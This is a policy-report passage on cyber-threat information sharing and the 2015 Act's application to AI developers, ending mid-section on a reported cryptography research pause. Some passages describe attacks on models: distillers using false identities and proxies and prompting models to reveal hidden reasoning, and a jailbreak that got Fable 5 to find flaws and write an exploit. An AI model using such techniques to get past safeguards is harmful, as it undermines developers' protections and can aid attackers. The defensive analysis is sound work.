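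The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general audits AIS every two years. The latest audit, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), gives these totals, which include a smaller category called defensive measures:

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
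| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65% from 2020 to 2024, and DHS OIG blamed inadequate outreach by CISA. The number of indicators did not track participation because it depended on a few large contributors. It collapsed in 2022 after one federal agency that had been sending about nine million stopped taking part. SC Media attributes the departure to security concerns.

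The recovery in 2024 also came mainly from one participant, a cybersecurity platform that joined that March and passes on indicators from its customers. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so CISA's total probably counts the same indicators twice. Without this company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

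A security company has an unusual incentive to contribute, because its customers pay it to know about attacks. An AI developer or a bank has less commercial reason to contribute. The AIS figures therefore fit the free-riding models fairly well, although companies may also have left because they found the indicators unhelpful.

The quality of the shared information has been a recurrent complaint. DHS OIG (2020) recommended that CISA improve it, and DHS OIG (2022) found only limited progress. According to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*, the 2022 audit concluded that the information was not always good enough for participants to identify and stop threats. CISA has since added a score to each indicator so that participants can filter out doubtful ones. Participants told CISA that finding indicators relevant to their industry was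 a bigger problem than the volume of indicators.

All the private AIS participants whom the inspector general's staff interviewed for the 2025 audit called it useful. But the auditors had asked 135 participants for their views and received only ten replies, none from a federal agency. Those who replied may well have been the most satisfied. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, which in 2024 came to more than $100,000 a year per participant.

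Other reviewers have been more favourable. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) found that the 2015 Act had helped sharing between government and others. An earlier joint review by several agencies' inspectors general, as summarised by Mondaq, found the sharing adequate but said barriers remained. Both findings concern whether information moved between organisations, not whether it stopped any attacks.

### Secret indicators for defence contractors

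AIS carries only unclassified indicators. In 2011, the Pentagon tested the value of classified ones in a pilot for defence contractors. The NSA gave classified signatures to internet providers, which used them to screen the contractors' traffic. In principle, this let the contractors benefit from the NSA's intelligence without seeing it.

Carnegie Mellon University evaluated the pilot for the Pentagon. *The Washington Post* reported in January 2012 that the participants had detected 52 cases of malicious activity. Only two were detected using NSA data that the companies did not already have.

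This is one of the few published figures that separate what government intelligence added from what companies could do without it. It comes from a small, early test, and the two extra cases could have been more serious than the other 50. Defence contractors were also among the best-protected companies in the country, so the NSA might have helped a weaker group more. But the leading AI developers resemble those contractors, since they too have large security teams and buy commercial threat intelligence.

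The Department of Homeland Security later offered a similar service to companies in other critical industries. CISA told its inspector general that in 2023 it had shared 2,315 classified indicators and defensive measures with a small number of companies. It closed the service that December because the classified indicators cost more in technology and staff than their presumed successes justified. A shortage of clearances does not seem to have been the reason, since CISA had 1,819 active clearances for people in private companies that year and its officials considered that number sufficient.

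This evidence weakens the case for a classified channel, mainly where the channel would be a secret feed of server addresses. It is less relevant to briefings on insiders or foreign plans. Both services used secret intelligence of the kind that goes out of date fastest, technical signatures for blocking hostile traffic. Neither tested a warning like the one in the invented Ohio case, where an agency knows which building a spy will enter and when.

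The NSA has since begun to work more closely with companies. Its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which opened in 2020, shares analysis with security companies and internet providers as well as contractors. It also gives contractors free services, including one that stops their computers from connecting to known malicious domains. Warning a single company that protects a million other businesses could help all of them.

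The agency describes some of this joint work and publishes the number of its industry partners, which had passed 1,000 by September 2024. Blocked connections are a better measure of prevented attacks than the number of partners, but many are automated attempts that other software would also have caught. No public evaluation appears to have repeated the 2012 comparison to establish how many attacks the contractors would have missed without the NSA.

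### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative and the banks

CISA's best evidence that sharing helps comes from a part of the JCDC that warns victims directly. After breaking into a network, ransomware gangs often wait hours or days before they lock the victim's files. Security researchers and companies sometimes notice the intrusion during that time and tell the JCDC, and CISA's regional staff then contact the victim.

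In March 2023 CISA reported that it had warned more than 60 organisations about intruders since the start of the year, and had confirmed that many of them removed the intruders before losing any data or access to it. It sent more than 1,200 such warnings over the whole of 2023. CISA did not say what share of the recipients would have been attacked without a warning, and some intruders might have given up or moved on. Even so, a confirmed removal is much better evidence than a count of indicators, because someone checked what the recipient did.

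These warnings had several advantages over AIS. Each went to one organisation, described an intrusion on its own network and came from a person who could answer questions. The organisation did not have to share anything in return, and the researchers who supplied the tips were not its competitors. This avoided most of the incentive problems in the three-company example.

FS-ISAC, the banks' exchange, has a longer record and a strong reputation, but its effect is harder to isolate. Between 2011 and 2013, hackers working for Iran flooded American banks' websites with traffic to make them unusable. According to a later US indictment, the hackers attacked 46 targets, most of them financial companies, on at least 176 days. Banks used FS-ISAC to share the addresses the traffic came from and the defences that had worked, so each bank could learn from earlier attacks on others.

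This plausibly shortened many of the disruptions. But the banks were also buying extra capacity and hiring specialist companies to filter traffic, and there was no similar group of banks without the warnings to compare them with. Simply comparing FS-ISAC's members with other banks would not settle the matter either. Banks that join tend to have more money and more interest in security, so they might suffer less damage even if the ISAC did nothing for them.

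### One warning that worked and one that did not

The clearest successes are individual cases in which investigators can follow a warning from its source to the defender. In a speech in June 2022, FBI Director Christopher Wray described a planned attack on Boston Children's Hospital the previous summer by hackers whom the Iranian government sponsored:

1. An intelligence partner told the FBI that the hospital was about to become a target.
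2. The FBI's Boston office rushed to notify the hospital.
3. It gave the hospital's security staff the information they needed to stop the threat.
4. The staff acted on it before the hackers disrupted the hospital's network.

The hospital confirmed that it had stopped the threat with the FBI's help. Nobody outside the investigation can tell how much damage the hackers would have done. A government advisory from November 2021 appears to describe the same case, in which Iranian hackers had already reached a network associated with the environmental controls of a children's hospital. The warning therefore probably came after the first break-in but before any serious harm. It also depended on intelligence that the hospital could not have collected itself.

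The Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the US Democratic Party nationally, received a similar warning with a very different result. *The New York Times* reported in December 2016 that an FBI agent had called the committee in September 2015 to say that Russian hackers had compromised at least one of its computers. The switchboard transferred him to the help desk. The technician who took the call was not sure that the caller really worked for the FBI, searched briefly and found nothing. The agent called several more times over the following weeks, but the technician did not return some of the calls.

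The committee did not bring in a security company to remove the hackers until about seven months after the first call. By then a second Russian group had broken in, and it stole emails that appeared online during the presidential election campaign.

The FBI correctly identified the attacker and the victim, and its call to the DNC came early enough to be useful. A record of the agency's activity would have counted that call as a warning delivered. But the FBI had no contact at the DNC who knew the agent who called and had the authority to order a proper investigation. This supports the case for the personal relationships that the NSA and JCDC try to build, even though counting the indicators they share does not capture the value of those relationships.

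### Activity and effect

A shared indicator prevents an attack only if the recipient does not already have it, receives it in time, uses it and would otherwise have been harmed. Most published figures do not measure any of these conditions. They are counts of indicators, members or meetings, which are easy to record and tend to increase when an agency needs to justify its budget. AIS grew nearly tenfold in 2024, but no one has shown that its participants became safer.

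Researchers have made more progress in measuring whether shared information is new. An analysis cited in *Proactively Detecting Threats* (2026) examined about six million pieces of threat information in the standard format, collected over nine years. It found 2,063 unique pieces a day, and nearly 38% were substantially redundant, even among those from a single provider. A company that subscribes to several sources may therefore receive the same warning many times.

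In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) studied a group of more than 4,000 volunteers who shared information about online scams during the COVID-19 pandemic. Security companies already knew most of what the group collected. Existing abuse-detection systems had identified 58.4% of the web domains on the group's blocklist by the time it listed them, but only 25.1% of the domains related to COVID-19. The group added the most where it focused on a new threat that general security companies had not yet covered.

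Yet according to *Helping hands*, domains related to COVID-19 made up less than 4% of the list, because the group drifted towards ordinary phishing. The group's size did little to help, and a smaller group that stuck to the subject might have produced a more useful list. The study also does not directly measure prevented attacks, since a new entry on a blocklist helps only if someone would otherwise have visited the domain.

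#### What the GAO's experts wanted

Experts keep asking for more sharing despite the thin evidence. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published on 20 November, draws on interviews, published research and a multi-day meeting with experts from government, industry and universities. Several of these experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders who use AI. Better sharing of threat information is one of the report's 16 policy options, along with more places to test AI tools and better basic security. GAO does not recommend any of the options.

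According to Bureaucracy Times, a blog about government, the experts told GAO that uncertainty about liability was a main reason companies hesitated to share information about AI tools. They wanted Congress to renew the 2015 Act for the long term, and noted that a law written before generative AI makes AI-specific threats hard to report. In a 2026 consultation for the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, another group of experts also called for more effective sharing.

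These experts know the obstacles from experience, so their views deserve some weight. But removing an obstacle would mainly increase the amount of sharing, and the three-company example suggests that even that might require a further incentive. The record of AIS suggests that sharing more indicators would not necessarily reduce successful attacks. GAO's subject is also broader than protecting AI developers, since it mostly concerns how organisations of all kinds use AI to defend their networks.

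### What carries over to AI developers

Some of these problems should be easier to solve in AI because there are few leading developers. A company that never contributes can go unnoticed in a system with hundreds of participants. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, so the others would soon notice if one had sent nothing for months, and they could stop sharing with it. They might still struggle to detect a company that sent minor findings and withheld the important ones.

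A small group is also more fragile. AIS lost most of its indicators when one agency left, and a developers' exchange could lose a sixth of its members, and perhaps a much larger share of its evidence, if one company left. If one company sees most of the distillation, as Anthropic may have done in 2025 and early 2026, the others benefit greatly from its reports but may have little to offer in return. That company would have the strongest reason to leave, so it might need another reward, such as better intelligence from the government.

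A specialised exchange is probably more valuable because AI developers have unusual assets. Ordinary threat feeds have millions of entries on phishing sites and malware, but few on resellers of fraudulent AI accounts or attempts to access model weights. Warnings about these threats would be more likely to be new to recipients, like the COVID-19-related domains in the study by Bouwman and colleagues. The same study also gives reason to avoid filling the exchange with general cyber threats that other organisations already track.

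AIS is a poor technical model for attacks that look like ordinary use, such as distillation. A firewall can block a hostile address without any information about why it is hostile. Distillation shows up only in patterns across many accounts, so developers would have to share context, which AIS participants often found lacking. Developers would also need analysts who can explain these patterns to one another, so a phone call between two specialists may be more useful than thousands of automated entries.

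The results for classified signatures may apply less well to insider threats. In the Pentagon's pilot, the contractors had already found most of the malicious traffic because it crossed their own networks. A bribed technician or a planted employee may leave no evidence there. Secret intelligence could therefore be more valuable against insiders than it was against hacking, though there is no public data to confirm this.

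AI developers could collect better evidence than earlier programmes did. For each warning, the recipient could record whether it already knew about the attacker, how long it took to respond and what it found. In distillation cases, it could also compare how many answers the fraudulent accounts had collected before it closed them, with and without an outside warning. An exchange could publish the combined results without revealing any company's customers or methods.

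That approach would not work for the theft of model weights, because such thefts are too rare and too often kept secret to produce useful statistics. Agencies and developers could test the channel instead. If the company's senior managers agreed, an agency could send an invented warning about a contractor at a data centre and time how long the security team took to verify the caller, find the contractor and check what he could access. If the message was still at the help desk a week later, both sides would have found a problem that they could not have found by counting shared indicators.

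## What legal protection do companies need before they share?

A developer that handles incoming warnings well may still hesitate to send its own. A customer could sue over the release of their data, or a reseller could sue over a false accusation. A regulator could treat the report as proof of poor security, and a journalist could obtain it through a public-records request. Sending the warning to a rival could also raise competition-law concerns. Congress passed the 2015 Act to remove most of these risks, but only for technical information about cyberattacks, and it has let the Act lapse twice since September 2025.

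### What the Act lets a company share

The Act covers cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. An indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of these:

- malicious reconnaissance, such as probing a network for weak points
- a security vulnerability, or a way to exploit one or defeat a security control
- a way to trick a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- the commands an attacker sends to machines under his control
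- the harm an incident caused or could cause, including a description of what the attacker took
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it.

According to the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), a newspaper, for example, may share the addresses flooding its website with traffic, and a manufacturer may share malware it found on its network before anyone ran it. Companies may also share background information if the threat makes no sense without it. A company might need to describe how a system normally behaves to show what the attacker changed.

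A defensive measure is anything a company applies to a computer system to detect, prevent or reduce a threat, such as a rule that flags a pattern of logins. The definition excludes measures that destroy or substantially harm someone else's system or data without permission. That exclusion could matter if developers follow the September advisory's suggestion to alter the answers they give suspected distillers. Making the answers a little less useful is probably safe, but trying to ruin the distiller's model would be harder to defend legally.

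Both categories depend on what counts as a cybersecurity threat. The Act defines it as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the system's security, availability, confidentiality or integrity, or that of the information in it. The definition has two exclusions that matter for AI developers, which are speech that the First Amendment protects and actions that "solely" break a consumer service's terms.

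A company must remove unrelated personal information, which it can do manually or with software. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), recent reviews by inspectors have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the Act.

### What a company gets in return

| Risk | Protection | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
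| Lawsuits | Courts must dismiss claims over monitoring or sharing that followed the Act | Reports to the federal government generally have to go through the Department of Homeland Security |
| Competition law | Rivals may exchange indicators and defensive measures, and help one another against a threat | No price-fixing or boycotts, and no exchange of customer lists or future competitive plans |
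| Public-records requests | Federal, state and local records laws do not apply | Covers only indicators and defensive measures |
| Regulators | They may not use what a company shared to regulate or punish its lawful activity | They may use it to inform cybersecurity rules, and may act on evidence from elsewhere |

Squire Patton Boggs' *DHS Releases Final Guidance on Sharing Cyber Threat Information* (2016) ties protection from lawsuits to the Department of Homeland Security's automated system, and the department also accepts reports by web form, by email and through ISACs. If the engineer in the earlier example reports the Dutch address through one of these routes, nobody can successfully sue her company for doing so. If she gives it only to her contact at the NSA, the Act still authorises her to share it and keeps it out of public records, but doesn't protect her company from lawsuits.

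A company can avoid this problem by reporting to CISA first, because the Act also protects later conversations with other agencies about an indicator the company has already shared. But Congress, responding to privacy objections in 2015, deliberately barred the president from giving the NSA its own protected reporting route. That restriction fits awkwardly with the White House's 2026 decision to give the NSA much of the work with developers.

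Companies also have this protection when they share with one another. The agencies did not have to issue guidance on that point, but they did so after several companies and the digital rights group CDT asked for it. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* requires a company that receives an indicator to obey any lawful restriction the sender has placed on it. For example, if OpenAI told Google not to pass on an address, Google would legally have to comply. But sharing an indicator does not entitle a company to receive anything in return, so the Act does nothing to stop free-riding.

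Sharing outside the Act can still be legal, but the company has to rely on other laws, its contracts and its lawyers' judgement, which usually takes longer.

### The Act applied to four AI cases

Congress wrote these definitions before large language models existed, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. No court appears to have ruled on any of the situations below, so the results are one reading of the text.

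| Case | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Malware aimed at a store of model weights | Clearly |
| Fraudulent accounts used for distillation | Arguably |
| A suspected insider | Not while it is only a suspicion; arguably once he misuses a computer system |
| A user asking for help with a weapon | No, though a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards is arguable |

#### Malware aimed at model weights

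Suppose a developer finds a hidden program on a server near its model weights. The program has been looking for very large files and sending data to a machine abroad. The developer may share the program, the foreign machine's address, the flaw that let the attacker in and a rule for detecting the same program elsewhere. It may also say that the attacker copied weights, just as the departments' guidance allows an engineering company to describe the kinds of files it lost to warn companies with similar files.

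The developer should be more careful about sharing the model's architecture and training data, which count as indicators only if they are needed to understand the attack.

#### Fraudulent accounts used for distillation

Distillation is the hardest case because the distiller behaves like a customer, asking questions and receiving answers while the system keeps working. The guidance excludes authorised activities that happen to cause problems, such as using a lot of bandwidth, and a distiller could argue that asking a million questions is similar. If the distiller only broke a consumer subscription's ban on training rival models, the conduct would not count as a threat under the Act.

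But the distillers in the 2025 and 2026 campaigns also used false identities and proxy networks to get around a block on users in China, which looks like a way to defeat a security control. Some also wrote prompts to make a model reveal reasoning that its developer keeps hidden. This plausibly harms the confidentiality of information in the system, and it is the best argument for treating distillation as a cybersecurity threat. The exclusion also mentions only *consumer* terms, so it may not apply to a company that broke a business contract for API access, though the conduct would still have to meet the main definition.

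A developer's legal position is therefore fairly strong when it shares proxy addresses and evidence of false identities, but weaker when it shares the questions asked by an account that used its owner's real name and a valid card. However, the pattern of those questions may be the only sign that the account belongs to a distiller.

Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance wants Congress to add distillation to the definitions, but he told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what companies need for AI. A cautious lawyer would notice that this coverage is arguable rather than clear.

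#### A suspected insider

Suppose a developer learns that one of its engineers lied about a previous job and has been meeting a foreign diplomat. He has not opened any files he shouldn't have. Nothing has happened on or through an information system, so there is no cybersecurity threat to report. The developer may take its suspicion to the FBI, but the Act would not protect it from a lawsuit if it was wrong. Warning other developers not to hire him would be even riskier, because he could sue for defamation or discrimination.

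If the engineer later copies part of the weights to his own drive, the developer can share how he did it. It may also be able to name him, because the duty to remove personal information does not cover details directly related to the threat, and his identity could be one. But his name would also have to be necessary to describe or identify the threat, and other companies can usually protect themselves if they know the method. A warning would also have been most useful before he copied the weights.

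#### A user asking for help with a weapon

If a user asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus, the request falls outside the Act because it threatens people rather than computers. Agencies may use indicators to respond to a threat to life, but such a request is not an indicator.

The prompt itself is a less clear case if it got past the model's safeguards, because the developer could describe it as a method of defeating a security control. A sceptic would reply that the safeguard is not a security control, because it protects the public rather than computers and data. This uncertainty has not stopped developers from exchanging such prompts through the Frontier Model Forum, but they can do that without identifying a user.

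A developer would have to look to other laws to share the user's name and messages. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 lets communications providers voluntarily give customers' messages to the government when they believe in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. It is unsettled whether a chatbot company counts as such a provider, and someone who asks about viruses over several months may not seem to present an emergency on any particular day. If Congress wants developers to report these users, it would be better to write a separate rule than to extend a law about hacking.

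### Competition law and distillation

Antitrust (competition) law normally makes companies careful about what they tell their rivals. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce it, said in a joint statement that they did not believe antitrust "is — or should be — a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that a malware signature is technical and reveals nothing about a company's prices or plans. Congress made this position law through the antitrust exemption in the 2015 Act.

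The exemption may not cover cooperation against distillation, because it applies only to help against a cybersecurity threat. If distillation doesn't count as one, ordinary antitrust law applies. Courts would then use the rule of reason, weighing an arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition. According to Just Security, narrow cooperation against distillation would probably pass this test. But the result depends on the facts of each case, so company lawyers have to assess each new kind of exchange, and cautious lawyers will limit it.

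Some of their caution is reasonable. Suppose four developers suspect an aggregator of serving distillers:

- If they compare payment cards and proxy addresses from fraudulent accounts, they reveal little about their businesses.
- If they compare how much the aggregator spends with each of them, they learn about one another's sales.
- If they agree to cut it off together, it could accuse them of a boycott. Each developer would be safer if it looked at the evidence and decided alone.

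Even if distillation were clearly a cybersecurity threat, the 2015 Act would not help much with the last two, because it does not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists and competitive plans. A warning about an unreleased model's hacking capabilities might also count as a competitive plan.

The 2014 statement gives companies only limited reassurance. It does not mention distillation, and it does not bind private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses under American antitrust law. In December 2024, the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left lawyers with less to rely on.

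The Law Reform Institute, the organisation behind the Just Security article, proposes two steps. The Justice Department and the FTC would first issue a statement like the one from 2014, confirming that narrow cooperation on distillation and other AI security risks is acceptable. Congress would then create a safe harbour for cooperation on a list of such risks, either in the Model Theft Act or when it renews the 2015 Act. The agencies could act quickly, but a later administration could withdraw their statement, and only Congress can protect developers from private lawsuits.

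This is a sensible order, and the first step would cost the government very little. The agencies do not appear to have taken it by December 2026, although the FTC's chairman has since become one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. A safe harbour would need limits on what developers may do together, or six of the industry's largest companies could cite security to shut out a smaller one.

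### CIPAC and ANCHOR-CI

The 2015 Act protects pieces of technical information, but much useful sharing happens in conversation. A power company with no indicator to report might still tell officials that it is worried about a supplier. From 2006, infrastructure companies and federal agencies held such conversations in the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC).

CIPAC's value was partly legal. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires an agency that seeks collective advice from a group of outsiders to announce the meetings, open them to the public and release the papers. The Department of Homeland Security had used a power in its founding law to exempt CIPAC, so companies could discuss their weaknesses with officials and plan a joint response without opening the meetings to the public, including potential attackers.

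The Department of Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2025. Companies could still talk to officials one at a time, but their lawyers had to ask whether a group meeting would count as an advisory committee. Since mid-2026, companies have been able to meet again through CIPAC's successor, ANCHOR-CI, but they may say less there than before because they no longer have the old liability protection.

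AI developers probably lost less than banks or power companies, because the United States does not treat AI as its own critical infrastructure sector and the leading developers have direct contacts at the NSA and CAISI. The gap would matter more if the government wanted them to plan jointly with their cloud and electricity suppliers for an attack. The 2015 Act would not cover those discussions because the plans would not be indicators.

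### Two lapses and a possible third

Congress set the 2015 Act to expire after ten years. It has since extended the Act only for short periods, through government funding bills, because Senator Rand Paul has blocked a longer renewal over his free speech provision.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act expired as a government shutdown began |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress renewed it until 30 January 2026 |
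| 30 January 2026 | It expired again, for several days |
| 3 February 2026 | A funding law extended it to 30 September 2026 |
| Early September 2026 | A stopgap funding law extended it to 11 December 2026 |
| 9 December 2026 | The House passed an extension to 19 March 2027 |

*Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) documents both lapses, and *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (Inside Privacy) gives the date of the law that ended the second. The September extension was uncontroversial, and the House approved the stopgap funding bill by 370 votes to 48 (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*). *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the new expiry date.

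The House introduced its latest extension on 8 December and passed it the next day by 344 votes to 74 (Santaliz, 2026, *House passes bill to avert government shutdown*). The Senate had not approved it by then. Senate leaders wanted a larger package with a farm bill, a surveillance law and more money for weapons (Freking, 2026, *The House passes a short-term government funding bill*). They had planned a test vote on their own version for 9 December but postponed it (Heckman, 2026, *House passes stopgap spending bill to avert government shutdown*). Congress then had two days to avoid a third lapse.

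Several longer renewals have been proposed. Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on Paul's committee, has proposed two bills that would extend the Act to 2035. A House committee unanimously approved another with the same end date, but the full House has not voted on it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress in November 2026 to put a renewal to 2035 in the annual defence bill. The Trump administration has also repeatedly called for a renewal of several years, according to Matishak.

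If the Act lapses, information that a company shared while it was in force keeps its protection. The February 2026 law also applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to Brown's Wiley Rein legal alert, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September, But Then What*. Companies that had kept sharing during the shutdown were therefore protected after all. But a lawyer who had to approve a report in October 2025 could not have known that Congress would restore the protection retroactively.

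### Did companies share less during the lapses?

The Congressional Research Service warned that without the Act, companies might share less with the government and one another, and that the market for security services to other companies "may collapse". It repeated this warning in a May 2026 update, after the Act had lapsed twice without any visible collapse. But the lapses were short and companies had good reason to expect a renewal, so the lapses are a poor test of what would happen if the Act ended permanently.

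The limited evidence suggests that the lapse of CISA 2015 had a small effect on sharing. Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) found that sharing continued during the first lapse, although companies had to reassess their risks. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* took a stronger view, that the expiry had "quietly reshaped" how organisations should approach sharing, but it offered a law firm's advice and did not measure what companies did.

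Daniel had noticed little change in sharing, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. This effect is hard to measure because nobody counts the companies that never joined. Davis Wright Tremaine similarly said that repeated short renewals make it difficult for companies to plan. Daniel had noticed fewer alerts from CISA over the year, but he attributed this to staff and budget cuts rather than the law.

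Nobody appears to have published monthly figures that would show whether sharing dipped in October 2025. The inspector general's audit of Automated Indicator Sharing stops at 2024. The companies that left the system before then had the Act's full protection, so they did not leave for fear of an expired law.

### Is legal protection indispensable?

Supporters of renewal argue that a company's lawyers will block sharing if the legal risks are unclear. The company that sends a warning bears all the legal risk, while other companies get most of the benefit, so even a small risk can stop it from sharing. The distillation exchange supports this argument, since doubts about antitrust law limited what developers told one another even when they had a common adversary.

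The opposing argument is that companies share information when doing so benefits them, and otherwise use liability as an excuse. Banks helped one another through the Iranian attacks before the Act existed, and when the government did offer protection, few companies contributed much to its automated system. A company would also rather blame the law than admit that it doesn't want to help its rivals or hear from a regulator.

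The record fits the second argument better for ordinary indicators. Sharing a hostile server's address carries little legal risk, and companies that have exchanged such addresses for years have contracts and habits that continue when legal protection lapses. Legal protection alone also did not change the outcome in the example with three developers.

Legal protection matters more when a developer has a reason to share but the law is unclear. Distillation is the obvious example. The developers were already exchanging evidence about it and wanted to exchange more, so a clearer rule would probably have an effect within months. Protection may also matter more for a small developer than for Google, because a startup cannot easily afford to have lawyers assess each report and might not survive a single large lawsuit.

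So a long renewal of the current Act would be worthwhile, mainly because it would let newcomers plan, but it would do little for AI security by itself. Daniel suggests renewing the current text for a medium term while Congress works on an update for AI. The update would help developers most, and it would also be a fairly good test of the two arguments. If Congress protected the sharing of fraudulent account patterns, the Frontier Model Forum could count its members' distillation reports before and after to see whether the lawyers had been the obstacle.

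## Agencies' power over companies, and who holds both to account

The 2015 Act protects a developer from lawsuits and regulators when it shares a warning, but the government can still cancel its contracts, restrict who may use its models or press it to drop a line of research. In 2026 the Trump administration cancelled Anthropic's Pentagon contracts and made it withdraw its newest models, and the NSA reportedly asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to pause work on cryptography. Developers now have to consider these disputes when deciding how much to tell an agency.

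### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products might let someone spy on or sabotage government systems. He also raised the possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

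Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon then sent two letters designating the company a supply-chain risk. Wiley Connect's *ICYMI* explains that each letter relied on a different law, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that the designation covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, which was much narrower than what Hegseth had announced.

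On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, without giving the company a chance to respond first. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memo that relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to Claude after delivering it. The Pentagon backed away from that claim in court, then argued that it could not trust the company, partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found this hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's continued contract negotiations with Anthropic.

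On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought Hegseth's concern was reasonable, because an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, had made a similar case against Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. This argument is a better reason to end a contract than to tell contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. A military customer needs to know that its software will work, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. Anthropic, which says the designation has cost it billions of dollars, asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to the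 Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*.

The dispute was about how the military could use Claude and did not involve threat intelligence. But the NSA, which was supposed to warn Anthropic about foreign spies, is part of the Pentagon, the department Anthropic was suing. The Pentagon had also given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. A company generally keeps such a clearance only while it has classified work, so a developer that loses its contracts could eventually lose the right to hold classified warnings on its premises. There is no public sign that this has happened to Anthropic.

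### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either one. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. HEAL Security reports that the department relied partly on a rule meant to keep technology from foreign military-intelligence services.

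The order came after Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak that got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Officials learned of the findings and contacted Anthropic. The administration's account of what happened next comes from an unnamed senior official in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* and from David Sacks, a Trump adviser whose post Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic gave its side in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and a source close to the company spoke to Fox Business.

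| Point in dispute | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| What officials asked for | Fix the flaw or withdraw Fable | Withdraw Fable within 90 minutes, with no details of the problem |
| How the company responded | Amodei refused, and the company brushed off the concerns | It never refused to fix anything, and its executives reached the White House within 15 minutes |
| How serious the jailbreak was | Serious enough to justify export controls, which officials imposed "reluctantly" | Minor, because weaker models could do the same things |

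Nobody has published a record of the calls, so outsiders cannot tell whose account of them is right. The technical point is easier to test. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including a Chinese one and its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration. These are Anthropic's own results, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test.

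Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Yet the executive order he was helping to carry out had set up only a voluntary testing scheme when it was signed ten days before the shutdown. Sacks denied that the episode was connected to the Pentagon dispute, according to Coinlive, and no public evidence contradicts him.

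### The reported request to pause cryptography research

Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told government officials that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The two companies had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models.

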